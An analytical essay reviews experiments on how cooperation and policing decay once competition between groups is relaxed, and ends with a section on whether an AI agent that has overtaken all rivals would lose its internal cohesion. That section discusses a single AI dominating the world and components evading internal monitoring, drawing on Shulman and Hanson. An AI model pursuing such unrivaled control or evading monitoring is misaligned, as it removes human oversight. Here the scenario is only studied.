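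Mutation accumulation experiments in worms test relaxed selection more directly. Researchers start each generation of a line from one or a few worms picked at random, so a worm with 30 offspring is about as likely to continue the line as one with 300. Selection among worms almost disappears, while selection among the mitochondrial genomes inside each worm continues.

*Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024) examines a defective genome that arose during such an experiment. The genome had lost 499 DNA letters from a gene needed for respiration, and its share within cells rose to 90 per cent although it significantly reduced the worms' fitness. *The conflict within* (2020), an earlier paper on the same deletion, reports that carriers disappeared within a few generations when they again competed with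 ordinary worms, but that the share of defective genomes increased in lines that started each generation from a single worm. *Friend turned foe* reports a similar increase for a different deletion, even though that deletion reduced the worms' fitness in competition by about 40 per cent.

The same mitochondrial deletion spreads or disappears depending on whether the worms compete, which is strong evidence for the effect of selection between worms. However, this evidence comes from the few lines in which a successful cheat arose, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Cooperation among mitochondrial genomes declined in both yeast and worms, but none of the studies showed that the host had lost its controls over them.

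### Social bacteria and a fungus

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* moves and feeds in swarms. When food runs out, thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where some become durable spores and many others die. Velicer, Kroos and Lenski (1998), in *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution in an unstructured habitat*, grew twelve populations for 1,000 generations in shaken liquid with plenty of food. The shaking and the low density of cells kept the bacteria from interacting. Most lines evolved to grow faster in the liquid, but they became worse at moving in groups and forming fruiting bodies, and they produced fewer spores.

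Cheating can't explain this loss, because there was little cooperation in the liquid for cheats to exploit. Mutation accumulation probably wasn't the main cause either. If the social behaviour depended on 200 genes, as in the earlier sporulation example, neutral mutations would disable it in only about two of the twelve lines in 1,000 generations. Since most lines declined, selection probably acted against social behaviour because it lowered fitness, or favoured mutations that improved growth and damaged social behaviour as a side effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also removed every benefit of cooperation, whereas a group without rivals may still need its members to cooperate.

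The same researchers later mixed some of the evolved bacteria with cooperative ones and starved them together (*Developmental cheating in the social bacterium Myxococcus xanthus*, 2000). Several of the evolved strains produced more than their share of the spores, although they formed few or none on their own. They had lost the behaviour where it was useless, but this loss made them effective cheats among cooperators. Fiegna and Velicer put such mixtures through repeated cycles of growth and starvation (*Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, 2003). Some cheats became so common that the population crashed and sometimes died out. Each mixture was in effect a single group, with no other groups to replace it.

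In the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, neighbouring individuals can fuse into one network of threads and share resources. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared strains that could fuse with strains that could not. Without fusion, each individual consisted almost entirely of close relatives, so a mutant that contributed less also harmed its own growth, whereas fusion let such a mutant exploit its neighbours. After repeated transfers of spores to fresh medium, cooperation remained high in the lines without fusion. It fell in every line with fusion, and spore yield in those lines dropped to about a third on average.

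The decline was clearly due to cheats, mutants that invested less in the shared network but did better than cooperative strains when fused with them. *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus* (2021) later found that the cheats had all lost the ability to start a fusion, although other individuals still fused with them. The cheats benefited only while fairly rare. One weakness of the original comparison is that blocking fusion changes how a fungus grows as well as how closely related its parts are, but the change in growth wouldn't produce mutants that thrive by exploiting others.

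The fungus experiment measured a loss of cooperation, not of policing, but it shows that a barrier between individuals can protect cooperation even if none of them punish cheats.

### Soybeans bred in fertilised soil

Soybeans and other legumes house soil bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, small swellings on their roots. The bacteria fix nitrogen, converting it from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) gives two reasons why strains that take food without fixing nitrogen can do well. Plants acquire their rhizobia from the soil rather than from their parents, so the bacteria don't depend on the success of one line of plants. A plant also usually houses several strains, so one strain can benefit from the work of the others.

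Legumes penalise nodules whose rhizobia fail to provide nitrogen. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues demonstrated this in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003) by replacing the air around soybean nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen. This prevented a normally helpful strain from fixing nitrogen, and it reproduced only about half as much. They found the same effect whether they treated whole plants, half of a root system or single nodules. The plants appeared to reduce the oxygen supply to the unproductive nodules.

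A plant that sanctions bacteria supplying little or no nitrogen benefits directly, because it saves the resources they would otherwise use. Selection on individual plants can therefore maintain the sanctions without competition between groups of plants. But the benefit shrinks in heavily fertilised soil, where a plant gets most of its nitrogen without the bacteria.

Kiers, Hutton and Denison (2007), in *Human selection and the relaxation of legume defences against ineffective rhizobia*, tested whether breeding under such conditions had weakened these defences. They grew six soybean cultivars, representing 60 years of breeding, with a mixture of effective and ineffective rhizobia. According to *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions*, the newer cultivars produced less seed than the older ones and fell further short of the yield they could reach with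 effective rhizobia. The second measure accounts for general differences in yield between cultivars.

This is the best evidence from these experiments that policing itself can decay, but it is indirect. A plant may yield less with mixed bacteria because it penalises idle nodules less, because it forms more of them, or because each one harms it more. Kiers and colleagues also compared the bacteria that the nodules released, and found only small differences between cultivars in the ratio of effective to ineffective bacteria. If newer cultivars had largely stopped penalising idle nodules, the differences would probably have been larger.

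Another possible explanation is that the strains in the experiment were more compatible with the older cultivars. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* notes that the same strain can work very well with one host and poorly with another. Six cultivars are also a small sample. Chance alone would rank the three oldest above the three newest one time in 20, and cultivars that share ancestors are not fully independent.

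Even if the sanctions did weaken, we don't know why. Sixty years is far too short for neutral mutations to do much damage, so any loss probably came from variants that were already in the breeding stock. Breeders use few parent plants, so weak sanctions could have become common by chance.

They could also have spread through pleiotropy. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding* suggests that genes for defence against disease might interfere with the symbiosis, so that breeding for defence would damage it. Or sanctions may be a burden that plants with weak sanctions partly avoided. The experiment didn't measure this burden, so its results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

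Results vary among other crops. Peas and broad beans formed partnerships with fewer of the rhizobia in a non-agricultural soil than their wild relatives did, and modern chickpeas associate with a less diverse set of rhizobia than their wild ancestor does. By contrast, *Influence of organic plant breeding on the rhizosphere microbiome of common bean* (2023) reports that modern beans accept a wider range of bacteria, including many that fix no nitrogen for them. Some commercial snap beans no longer form nodules.

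However, the range of bacteria a plant accepts is a poor measure of how well it sanctions them. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* tested peas with two strains that differed only in whether they could fix nitrogen. The peas admitted both equally and later penalised the strain that could not. A crop could therefore accept many poor partners and still sanction them effectively.

*No disruption of rhizobial symbiosis during early stages of cowpea domestication* (Ortiz-Barbosa, Torres-Martínez and colleagues, 2022) compared wild cowpeas with early domesticated ones and found that the domesticated plants still formed more nodules with helpful rhizobia and penalised ineffective strains. African farmers had developed these cowpeas in poor soils, where the plants still needed their bacteria, so we would expect them to keep these traits if fertiliser caused the loss in soybeans. But domestication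 also reduced genetic diversity less in cowpeas than in soybeans, so fewer useful variants may have disappeared by chance. The comparison with soybeans is also limited because the cowpeas were early varieties rather than products of modern breeding.

### Less helpful bacteria in fertilised fields

Fertiliser can also change the bacteria. *Long-term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less cooperative mutualists* (Weese et al., 2015) compared rhizobia from Michigan field plots that had received extra nitrogen for 22 years with rhizobia from unfertilised plots nearby. Clover grown with rhizobia from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30 per cent less biomass and had less chlorophyll than clover grown with the others. Because the researchers tested all the strains under the same conditions, the difference between the bacteria was probably inherited rather than a temporary response to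 the soil.

Cooperation decayed in this study, but the study didn't test whether the clover in the field had become worse at policing. Over shorter periods, legumes continue to favour the more helpful rhizobia even in nitrogen-rich soil. The clover might therefore have policed as well as before, but with less effect on the bacteria. A plant that needs less nitrogen may feed its nodules less, and then even a well-rewarded strain gains little over its competitors.

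*Short-term fertilizer application alters phenotypic traits of symbiotic nitrogen fixing bacteria* notes that fertiliser may also favour rhizobia that grow well in rich soil outside the plant. These strains aren't necessarily cheats, since their advantage doesn't come from exploiting a host. Fertiliser also helps taller plants shade out legumes, so the rhizobia may have had fewer hosts, or hosts with less food to give them.

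A genetic follow-up, *Ecological genomics of mutualism decline in nitrogen-fixing bacteria* (2016), found that the two sets of rhizobia differed in a DNA region containing genes important for the symbiosis. The pattern of variation there suggested that selection in the fertilised plots had favoured the less helpful variants. Drift is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the pattern can't show what advantage those variants had.

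Researchers are still trying to identify what caused the decline in cooperation. GEMS's *untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* describes an experiment by Mackenzie Caple, Jen Lau and Katy Heath with soil from plots that have received nitrogen for 30 years. They use small greenhouse communities to separate the effects of nitrogen, light and the number of legumes, and to see whether the decline recurs. Lau told the LTER Network, which runs long-term ecological experiments, that only further work would show whether the bacteria become cooperative again after fertilising stops.

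### Drift, saved costs or cheats?

| Organism | What the experiment or breeding weakened | What declined | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour beetles | Selection between populations | Population size | Selection within populations, including for cannibalism; perhaps inbreeding |
| Yeast and nematodes | Selection among cells or worms | Share of working mitochondrial genomes | Advantage of cheats |
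| *Myxococcus* | Opportunities for social interaction | Movement in groups, fruiting bodies and spores | Saved cost or pleiotropy |
| *Neurospora* | Relatedness within a fused network | Cooperation and spore yield | Advantage of cheats |
| Soybeans | Need for helpful rhizobia | Yield with mixed rhizobia, possibly through weaker policing | Unknown |
| Clover rhizobia | Probably the plants' need for nitrogen | Benefit to the plant | Selection, though its source is unclear |

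The advantage of cheats is the best-supported cause of the decay in the mitochondria and the fungus, and it probably contributed in the beetles. Avoiding the trait's fitness cost is a good explanation only for *Myxococcus*, where pleiotropy could have produced the same result. None of the experiments shows that drift was the main cause, though it remains possible for the soybeans.

These results don't show how often each cause operates in nature. Many of the researchers deliberately studied systems in which cheats could arise, and a cheat with a large advantage spreads quickly enough to be noticed. Neutral decay is much slower, so drift could matter a great deal over longer periods without appearing in experiments of this length.

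There is much less evidence on policing than on cooperation. Soybeans are the only case in which policing may have decayed, and a soybean plant polices its bacteria for its own benefit. In the models of policing within a single group, by contrast, members lose fitness by controlling one another, and everyone shares the benefit. None of these experiments ended such a group's competition with other groups and measured how much its members still policed one another many generations later.

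## What can hold a collective together without rivals

Several things besides competition with other groups can keep a group's members working together. Cheats may keep arising, so defences against them stay useful. Members may have lost the ability to live alone. Unstable arrangements may break down and leave only stable ones. Or the group may copy its members so accurately that there is no variation for selection or drift to act on.

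### Cancer as a permanent threat

Defences against cancer remain useful even to an animal with no competitors or predators, because the threat comes from its own cells. Whenever a cell divides, a mutation may start a lineage that multiplies at the body's expense. By contrast, a ground squirrel's resistance to venom loses its use when the rattlesnakes disappear.

They also seem to match the size of the threat. A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse and lives some 30 times as long, so a human body has far more cells that could become cancerous and far more time in which they could do so. If human cells turned cancerous as readily as mouse cells do, nearly everyone would die of cancer young. The epidemiologist Richard Peto drew attention to this puzzle in the 1970s. The usual explanation is that large, long-lived animals evolved stronger defences, such as elephants' extra copies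 of a tumour-suppressing gene.

However, the selection that built these defences acts among animals. Cancer makes a defence useful, but the defence persists because better-defended animals leave more offspring. If an animal were the only one of its kind and never reproduced, a fault in its defences might kill it, but no better-defended animal would take its place.

Even in ordinary populations, this selection weakens with age. The biologist Peter Medawar based an explanation of ageing on this in the early 1950s. Suppose the animals of some species never age, but accidents kill a fifth of them every year and the survivors breed at a steady rate. On average, an animal then produces a fraction 0.8ᵗ of its offspring after age t. A carrier of a mutation that kills at age 5 therefore loses 33 per cent of its expected offspring, compared with 1.2 per cent if the mutation kills at age 20 and only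 0.013 per cent if it kills at age 40. In a population of 1,000, Ns for the mutation that kills at age 40 is about 0.13, so drift would fix it about three-quarters as often as a harmless one. Mutations with late effects accumulate, so the animals begin to age.

Defences against cancer can fail late in life for the same reason. Cancer becomes more common with age partly because a cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous, but the time this takes can't by itself explain why cancer is common in two-year-old mice and rare in people until they are decades older. Old animals need their defences more than young ones do, but selection does less to maintain them in old age. A collective that leaves no descendants isn't subject to such selection at any age.

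A collective without rivals can maintain its defences against cheats if members gain by fighting them. Part of the immune system works similarly against infections. When an antibody-producing cell binds to an invader, it multiplies, so the body builds up the cells that recognise the invader best. This is selection among defenders within one body. But the body's genes restrict multiplication to useful cells, and selection among bodies shaped those genes. Cells that escape this restriction can cause lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. A collective that rewards members for policing cheats would likewise have to protect its system of rewards. It would also have to keep rewarding those members when cheats were rare and policing seemed to achieve little.

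### Members that cannot live alone

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 1995 that major transitions often last because of what they called contingent irreversibility. An entity that has long replicated as part of a larger whole may lose the ability to replicate alone, for reasons that have little to do with why the whole first formed. Most of the genes that mitochondria need, for example, are now in the cell's nucleus. A worker honeybee can lay eggs that develop into males, but she can't found a colony.

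A trait becomes entrenched when other traits depend on it, so that losing it is harmful even after it no longer serves its original function. Sexual reproduction is entrenched in mammals partly because some of the genes an embryo needs are active only in the copy inherited from the father. A female that stopped mating could not produce viable young, even if sex no longer brought its original benefits.

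Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, modelled how entrenchment could begin among cells that have only recently started living in groups. Such groups evolve easily. Multicellular life has arisen at least 25 times, and yeast cells form clusters after losing the function of just one gene. But groups should also be easy to lose. Where nothing favours clusters, clustered yeast is about 10 per cent less fit than single cells. A green alga forms colonies when it detects a predator's chemicals, but single cells displace the colonies when the predator is absent.

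In the model, conditions alternate between favouring group cells and favouring single cells, and cells of the wrong type have a fitness lower by c. A mutation that helps a group cell by an amount Δs when conditions favour groups gives it one-fifth of that benefit when they don't. If the mutation is a ratchet, it also lowers the fitness of any descendant that reverts to single life by Δs. When conditions turn against groups, the advantage of reverting after one such mutation is

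- c − Δs/5 for an ordinary mutation
- c − 6Δs/5 for a ratchet mutation

Libby and colleagues set the initial disadvantage of group cells, c, at 0.1 and the average effect of a ratchet, Δs, at about 0.029. If mutations' effects add up, three average ratchets remove the whole advantage of reverting, compared with about 18 ordinary mutations. In the simulations, the longer a population had lived under conditions that favoured groups, the longer its group cells lasted when conditions changed. But when c was 0.5, ratchets made no visible difference in the time simulated.

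Another kind of ratchet makes reversion rarer, for instance by deleting a gene that single cells need. While conditions favour groups, a group cell that produces single cells wastes offspring, so selection reduces the rate of switching. In the simulations, the rate fell from one in ten reproductions to about one in a thousand. The two kinds of ratchet reinforce each other. If conditions change every ten generations and the favoured type's advantage, c, is 0.1 in both environments, the population grows fastest when about 20 per cent of new cells switch type. If ratchet mutations cut the advantage of single life to 0.07, the best switching rate drops below one in a million.

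These ratchets accumulate while group life is still beneficial. Competition between groups could therefore entrench group life so that it persists after the competition ends, but only if the competition lasts long enough. Nobody knows how common ratchet mutations are in nature. One candidate is the higher rate of cell death that evolved repeatedly in clustered yeast. It may help clusters by keeping them small enough to grow quickly, but would presumably harm a cell living alone.

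Experiments on reversal suggest that entrenchment can take a long time. María Rebolleda-Gómez and Michael Travisano reported in 2019 that when they selected against clustering in recently evolved multicellular yeast, single cells quickly evolved in every population. Selection for clustering reduced the rate of reversal only slightly. Those yeasts had lived in groups for a tiny fraction of the time that animal cells have, so the result is weak evidence about older collectives.

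### Dependence through lost abilities

Relaxed selection can create dependence. In *Ecological interactions drive evolutionary loss of traits*, Ellers, Kiers and colleagues (2012) use the term "compensated trait loss" for an organism's loss of a trait because a partner supplies its function. Humans and other primates can't make vitamin C. Their ancestors got plenty from fruit, and mutations disabled a gene needed to produce it. The loss has no visible effect until the fruit runs out, as it did for sailors who developed scurvy on long voyages.

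Both partners can lose abilities in this way. Pea aphids have lost several genes for making amino acids. The *Buchnera* bacteria inside them still have those genes but have lost much of their genome. Some ants that live on acacias lack the working gut enzyme that other ants use to digest sucrose. The acacias feed them sucrose-free nectar, which is also less attractive to ants that don't defend the plant.

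Ellers and colleagues found that many kinds of organism have lost traits whose function a partner provides, although few cases have all the evidence they recommend: experiments showing that the partner provides the function, damaged genes, and relatives that still have the trait. They suspect that many more cases have gone unnoticed. If so, a partnership may last partly because its members have lost the abilities they would need to leave.

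Dependence prevents members from leaving, but not from exploiting the others. The same survey includes wasps that can't make their own fat and whose larvae take it from the insects they live on. Tumour cells depend completely on the body they grow in and still destroy it. Nearly all tumours die with that body, apart from a few that spread between animals, such as one that dogs transmit when mating. The shortened mitochondrial genomes found in yeast and worms also spread inside cells that they can't exist without.

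If a single group fails, its dependent members suffer whether they cooperate or cheat, so dependence doesn't put cheats at a disadvantage. Losing abilities can also make the group more fragile. Ellers and colleagues describe the Black Queen hypothesis, on which bacteria lose a useful function because some of their neighbours perform it and can't keep the benefits to themselves. For example, some marine microbes have lost genes that protect against hydrogen peroxide because others remove it from the water. Selection can favour this loss as long as enough producers remain. Policing could decline in the same way because of second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the policing to others.

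### One planet without competitors

Biologists have argued for more than forty years about whether the Earth, a system without rivals, can have adaptations. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things regulate the atmosphere and climate and so keep the planet habitable. The molecular biologist Ford Doolittle objected in a 1981 review that natural selection could produce such regulation only if organisms that contributed to it left more offspring than those that didn't, and that there is no general reason why they should. Boyle (2025) quotes the review at length in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*.

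Richard Dawkins argued in 1982 that selection for well-regulated planets would require a universe full of dead planets with a few successful ones among them. The successful planets would also have to spread copies of their life to new planets.

Both sides accept that life affects the climate, but they disagree about whether life evolved to keep the Earth habitable or does so only as a by-product. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, give the example of earthworms, whose burrowing aerates the soil and increases plant diversity. That benefit doesn't explain why worms evolved to burrow.

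Doolittle later changed his mind. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, he defended a form of selection that works through survival alone, which he had modelled in 2014. Suppose that 500 inhabited planets have a stabilising feature and 500 lack it. In each period, life dies out on 1 per cent of the planets with the feature and on 5 per cent of those without it. After 100 periods, about 183 planets with the feature and about 3 without it still have life. The share of inhabited planets with the feature has risen from 50 to 98 per cent, although no planet has reproduced.

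With only one planet, there are no shares to change. If the planet was equally likely to have or lack the feature at the start and it survives all 100 periods, an observer can infer that it is about 62 times as likely to have the feature as to lack it. But surviving did not give it the feature, and even with the feature it had only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long. Doolittle replies that a longer-lasting system has more time to acquire further stabilising changes. This is true, but the extra time doesn't make stabilising changes any more likely than destabilising ones.

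Hermida and Okasha accept that survival alone can count as natural selection in a population, but not in a single system. They use the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a school class in which every child is good at music, either because the school trained them or because it admitted only musical children. Natural selection works like selective admission, by changing which individuals make up a population, whereas a planet that becomes more stable is like a child who learns to play. We also couldn't tell from one surviving planet whether a stabilising feature saved it or it was just lucky, as we can't tell from one toss whether a coin is biased. They conclude that the original objection was basically correct.

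Doolittle also proposed that the Earth did have competitors. All known life descends from one ancestor, which probably lived alongside others whose descendants died out. Hermida and Okasha answer that those other lineages must have disappeared very early, before most of the features that the Gaia hypothesis tries to explain had evolved. Competition with them therefore can't have selected for those features.

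### Settling into a stable state

Supporters of Gaia have since put more weight on a process that needs no population. Lenton, Daines and colleagues call it sequential selection in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*. They drew on a machine built by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby in the 1940s. It rewired itself at random whenever a variable left its set range, and stopped when it found a stable arrangement. Life on Earth might similarly disrupt its environment, nearly die out and reorganise until it reaches a state that lasts.

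Lenton and colleagues describe the process as "satisficing rather than optimising", because it can find an arrangement that works but can't refine it as natural selection would. It also requires life to survive every collapse. If life has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. Boyle objects that the theory assumes this luck rather than explaining it.

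The process may do better if something carries over from one state to the next. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton, 2025) describes computer models in which new species occasionally disrupt an established community. Species that survive one disruption can form part of the next community, and on average the community becomes larger, more diverse and harder to disrupt. Some simulated worlds still die out. Boyle doubts that greater diversity generally brings stability, an assumption ecologists have long disputed.

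Lenton agrees that a single Gaia can't evolve by natural selection at the planetary level. The remaining dispute is partly over words. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), who support the Gaia hypothesis, consider it irrelevant whether biologists call the proposed mechanisms Darwinian. They ask only that the hypothesis be consistent with natural selection. They regard selection by survival as close to a tautology unless the surviving system also changes.

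A tendency to settle into lasting states doesn't necessarily preserve cooperation. In the earlier example of a single group with a basic fitness of 1, a group made up entirely of cheats is stable too. Its members do worse than they would in a group of cooperators, but a lone cooperator among them would do even worse. Many poor arrangements can persist, because persistence rules out only those that destroy the collective or keep changing.

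Another model Lenton describes suggests a more promising way to preserve cooperation. It simulates microbes in flasks, where each microbe's waste can feed others. In a single flask, the microbes usually evolve to recycle nutrients efficiently, because they gain by consuming what others leave over. But occasionally, microbes that exploit an unused resource change the conditions so quickly that everything dies.

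When several flasks exchange some of their contents, communities that improve their surroundings become denser and spread into other flasks. In one version, recycling puts microbes at a disadvantage to cheats that don't recycle, but recycling can prevail because flasks with recyclers support more microbes and send out more colonists. Environmental regulation works best at intermediate rates of mixing. With too much mixing, the flasks would become a single group and lose the differences that selection between them acts on.

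A collective without outside rivals could retain selection between groups by dividing into partly separate communities that compete. This works only if the communities differ in heritable ways, the more successful ones replace the others, and none grows powerful enough to take over the whole. The competition favours whatever helps a community spread, which may not be what keeps the collective together.

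### Mechanisms fixed in advance

Selection and drift both require heritable variation, so a mechanism can outlast the selection that produced it as long as the collective prevents variants from arising or spreading. Many animals set aside their reproductive cells early in development, so a mutation in the skin or liver is not passed to offspring. They also begin life as a single cell, so all the cells of a new body start out nearly identical. Libby and colleagues contrast these animals with social amoebae and myxobacteria, which form groups from separate cells and have evolved other defences, including policing.

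However, the single-cell stage removes variation only when an animal reproduces. An adult's cells keep accumulating mutations, and the animal cannot start again from one cell. A collective that lasts indefinitely without reproducing would have to correct its errors while still functioning.

A collective without rivals could preserve a policing mechanism by keeping spare copies of the instructions it depends on. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being damaged between one inspection and the next, a single copy that can't be repaired lasts about 1,000 inspections on average. If the collective keeps three copies and restores any that disagrees with the other two, it loses the instructions only when at least two copies fail between inspections. The chance of this is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, so the instructions last about 330,000 inspections. With five copies and the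 same repair rule, they last about 100 million.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently and that the inspections never stop. If the inspection system has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking permanently at each inspection, three copies last only the time of about 11,000 inspections, and most of that time passes before the system breaks. Adding more copies then helps very little, so the collective must protect the means of repair as thoroughly as the instructions.

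Living things have not always kept their copying of DNA accurate. In some of Lenski's bacterial populations, mutations damaged the machinery that repairs DNA, which raised the mutation rate. The damage spread along with the useful mutations it helped to produce. Selection can therefore favour a loss of copying accuracy even though most of the resulting mutations are harmful or useless.

Perfect copying would prevent this, but it would also stop new defences from evolving, because selection would have no variants to act on. If a fixed mechanism fails to detect a new kind of cheat, the collective can respond only by recognising the failure and deliberately changing the mechanism.

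## Would an unrivaled AI agent lose its cohesion? The argument premise by premise

A collective that can recognise a failing defence and deliberately redesign it has an option that no animal body has. An AI agent might have that option, so the biology of relaxed selection may apply to it only in part. The argument that an agent without rivals would nevertheless lose its cohesion has five premises:

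1. The agent acts as one because costly mechanisms keep its parts working together.
2. Competition with other agents built those mechanisms or kept them in working order.
3. Once the rivals are gone, nothing else penalises the loss of the mechanisms.
4. The mechanisms differ between copies or versions of the agent's parts, and later copies inherit the differences.
5. Differences that nothing penalises accumulate, and variants that cost less spread.

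If all of these premises are true, the mechanisms decay, but the premises don't determine how fast. They also don't imply that the agent breaks up as soon as the mechanisms are gone. Parts that are still identical have little to compete over, so conflict would begin only when some of them began to differ.

### Who holds which premise

None of the works that contain these premises makes the whole argument. The claim that only rivals maintain cohesion appears most plainly in *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a conversation between two members of a discussion group. One holds that bodies and states function only because of outside competition, since cells would not band together unless they had to, and a government without foreign rivals would accumulate corruption. The other replies that single cells were surviving perfectly well, and the ones that banded together merely reproduced more effectively.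 On that view, competition can explain why bodies arose even if bodies could last without it.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a reason to expect rivalry to build cohesion in software. An emulation is a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Its owner could save it at its most productive moment, run a copy for a short job, delete that copy and start another for the next job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks, but an emulation that cared about its own survival would resist deletion. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. In an open market, owners would make more copies until wages barely covered the cost of computing, and even a modest advantage in productivity would then let superorganisms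 outbid everyone else.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* supports the premise about inherited differences. He describes digital minds that are easy to copy and modify, so they might evolve quickly and lose structures they no longer use, much as whales lost their feet. But his digital minds lose these structures because they compete. He is describing what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and he lists a world government among the things that could prevent it.

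The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to stating the conclusion, though he writes about governments and cultures. Applying the premises to the internal cohesion of a single AI agent is a reconstruction, and so is the inference that unpenalised differences build up inside an agent once it loses its rivals.

### Hanson's rot thesis

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asked whether global governance might make the whole world system decay. Biospheres and industries with many firms tend to accumulate improvements, while organisms, empires, legal codes, large programs and individual firms grow at first and then decline. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, although they don't seem to die at a higher rate. In a note added in 2023, Hanson cited a survival analysis by Marten Scheffer and colleagues as evidence that ancient states decayed with time.

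Hanson includes the loss of outside competition among the drawbacks that other writers had already identified. As external threats weaken, political processes can turn to internal conflict, and those in power can suppress dissent and entrench themselves. His own addition, rot, comes from interdependence between a system's parts. Engineers divide a program into modules so that they can change one without touching the rest. But new features, hardware and customers tend to require matching changes in several modules, which must then stay matched. Every later change becomes more expensive, until it is cheaper to write a new program. Simplifying the old program's structure only postpones its replacement.

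Hanson returned to the subject in *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, in conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard. He pointed out that software becomes harder to change even though computer memory can preserve every bit of a file for a century. Callard asked why engineers don't make changes without creating new dependencies. Hanson said he had no good answer, only his experience of writing a lot of software. His thesis therefore rests on a familiar pattern, and nobody has derived it from a more basic principle that would show whether a much more capable programmer would face the same problem.

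Rot in this sense reduces an agent's flexibility, not its cohesion. Parts that depend on one another more closely are harder to separate, so a rotting agent might even become harder to break up. It would also become harder to repair. If a new kind of cheat got past its policing, the agent might be unable to improve that policing without disturbing everything connected to it.

Hanson's examples also count against the idea that competition keeps a system sound, since firms rot even while they compete. Competition lets younger firms take an old firm's customers, but it doesn't reverse the old firm's decline. Removing all rivals would thus not start the rot, though it would remove the usual replacements for a system that had rotted. An unrivaled agent could still rewrite itself from scratch, as companies do with old software. The new version would have to take over without leaving a period when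 neither version was policing the agent's parts.

Two later posts deal with competition more directly. Hanson invented futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he considers what would happen if it worked. Weak government may be a large part of why societies have had so much competition, which drove their cultures to evolve adaptively. Strong government could let a society manage with less competition, and its culture might then drift into dysfunction. The post comes close to describing relaxed selection, with norms and practices as the things that vary. However, Hanson also thinks a capable government could reverse the decay if it were directed towards adaptive goals.

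In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world government whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might block every rival while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. The government stays unified throughout, but the culture beneath it decays. Hanson thinks a long-term goal inconsistent with the collapse of civilization might prevent this, so in his view the outcome depends heavily on the government's goal.

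### Cohesion may be cheap

An AI agent would use time and resources to stay cohesive, for example by monitoring its components, checking updates, storing spare copies and waiting for distant parts to agree. One commenter on *A Brief Chat on World Government* guesses that merged AI systems would use a fraction of 1 per cent of their resources on monitoring. Nobody has measured this, but an agent in control of everything around it could presumably devote much more.

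Abundant resources don't by themselves protect a mechanism, because selection depends on the differences between variants, not on how much the agent can spare. Suppose the agent gives more computing power to components that produce more with what they already have. A variant that skips its share of the monitoring saves 0.1 per cent of its computing power and grows by that much relative to the others in each round of allocation. It needs about 9,200 rounds to rise from 1 per cent of the components to 99 per cent, which takes a little over a year if the agent reallocates every hour. If the agent instead assigns computing power by a plan that ignores such differences, the saving gives the variant no advantage and it doesn't spread.

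Distance would make cohesion harder to maintain. The opening speaker in the *Brief Chat* worries that the speed of light would permanently divide a civilization spread across planets into competing factions. A signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun, so central policing would respond to events there years late. The premise that cohesion is costly is therefore much more plausible for an agent spread between stars than for one in a few connected data centres. The distant parts might also become rivals, in which case the agent would no longer be unrivaled.

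### Rivals reward unity and thrift

An AI agent that overtook all its competitors within a few years would have gone through few or no rounds of selection among agents, so its cohesion would come mostly from its engineers and its own planning. Assadi makes the related point that technology now changes too quickly for selection among human institutions to spread the practices that suit one level of technology before the next arrives.

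Rivalry could still have mattered indirectly. Companies that compete for customers have a reason to build systems whose parts don't work against each other, and they might care less about this if they had the market to themselves. But a design that competition encouraged will remain after the competition ends unless someone or something changes it.

Competition can also damage cohesion. Shulman warns that fierce enough competition might force superorganisms to adopt alterations that raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or changed values. Assadi's digital minds lose their unused structures under the same pressure. In Lahti and colleagues' framework, rivals create one pressure that favours unity and another that favours using fewer resources, and both disappear with the last rival. If the pressure to economise had been stronger, the agent's cohesion mechanisms would be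 safer without rivals. The premise that rivals maintained cohesion omits this second pressure, and nobody knows how the two would compare for AI agents.

### What else could penalise disunity

An agent whose parts fight one another badly enough will destroy itself, with or without rivals. The sceptic in the *Brief Chat* accepts that this limits how dysfunctional an organisation can become, but expects organisations to degrade until they reach that limit. They can then survive one crisis but not two at once. Suppose major crises begin at random about once a century and each lasts a year. Two will overlap about once in 10,000 years. That might be acceptable for a government, but not for an agent that is supposed to last for millions of years.

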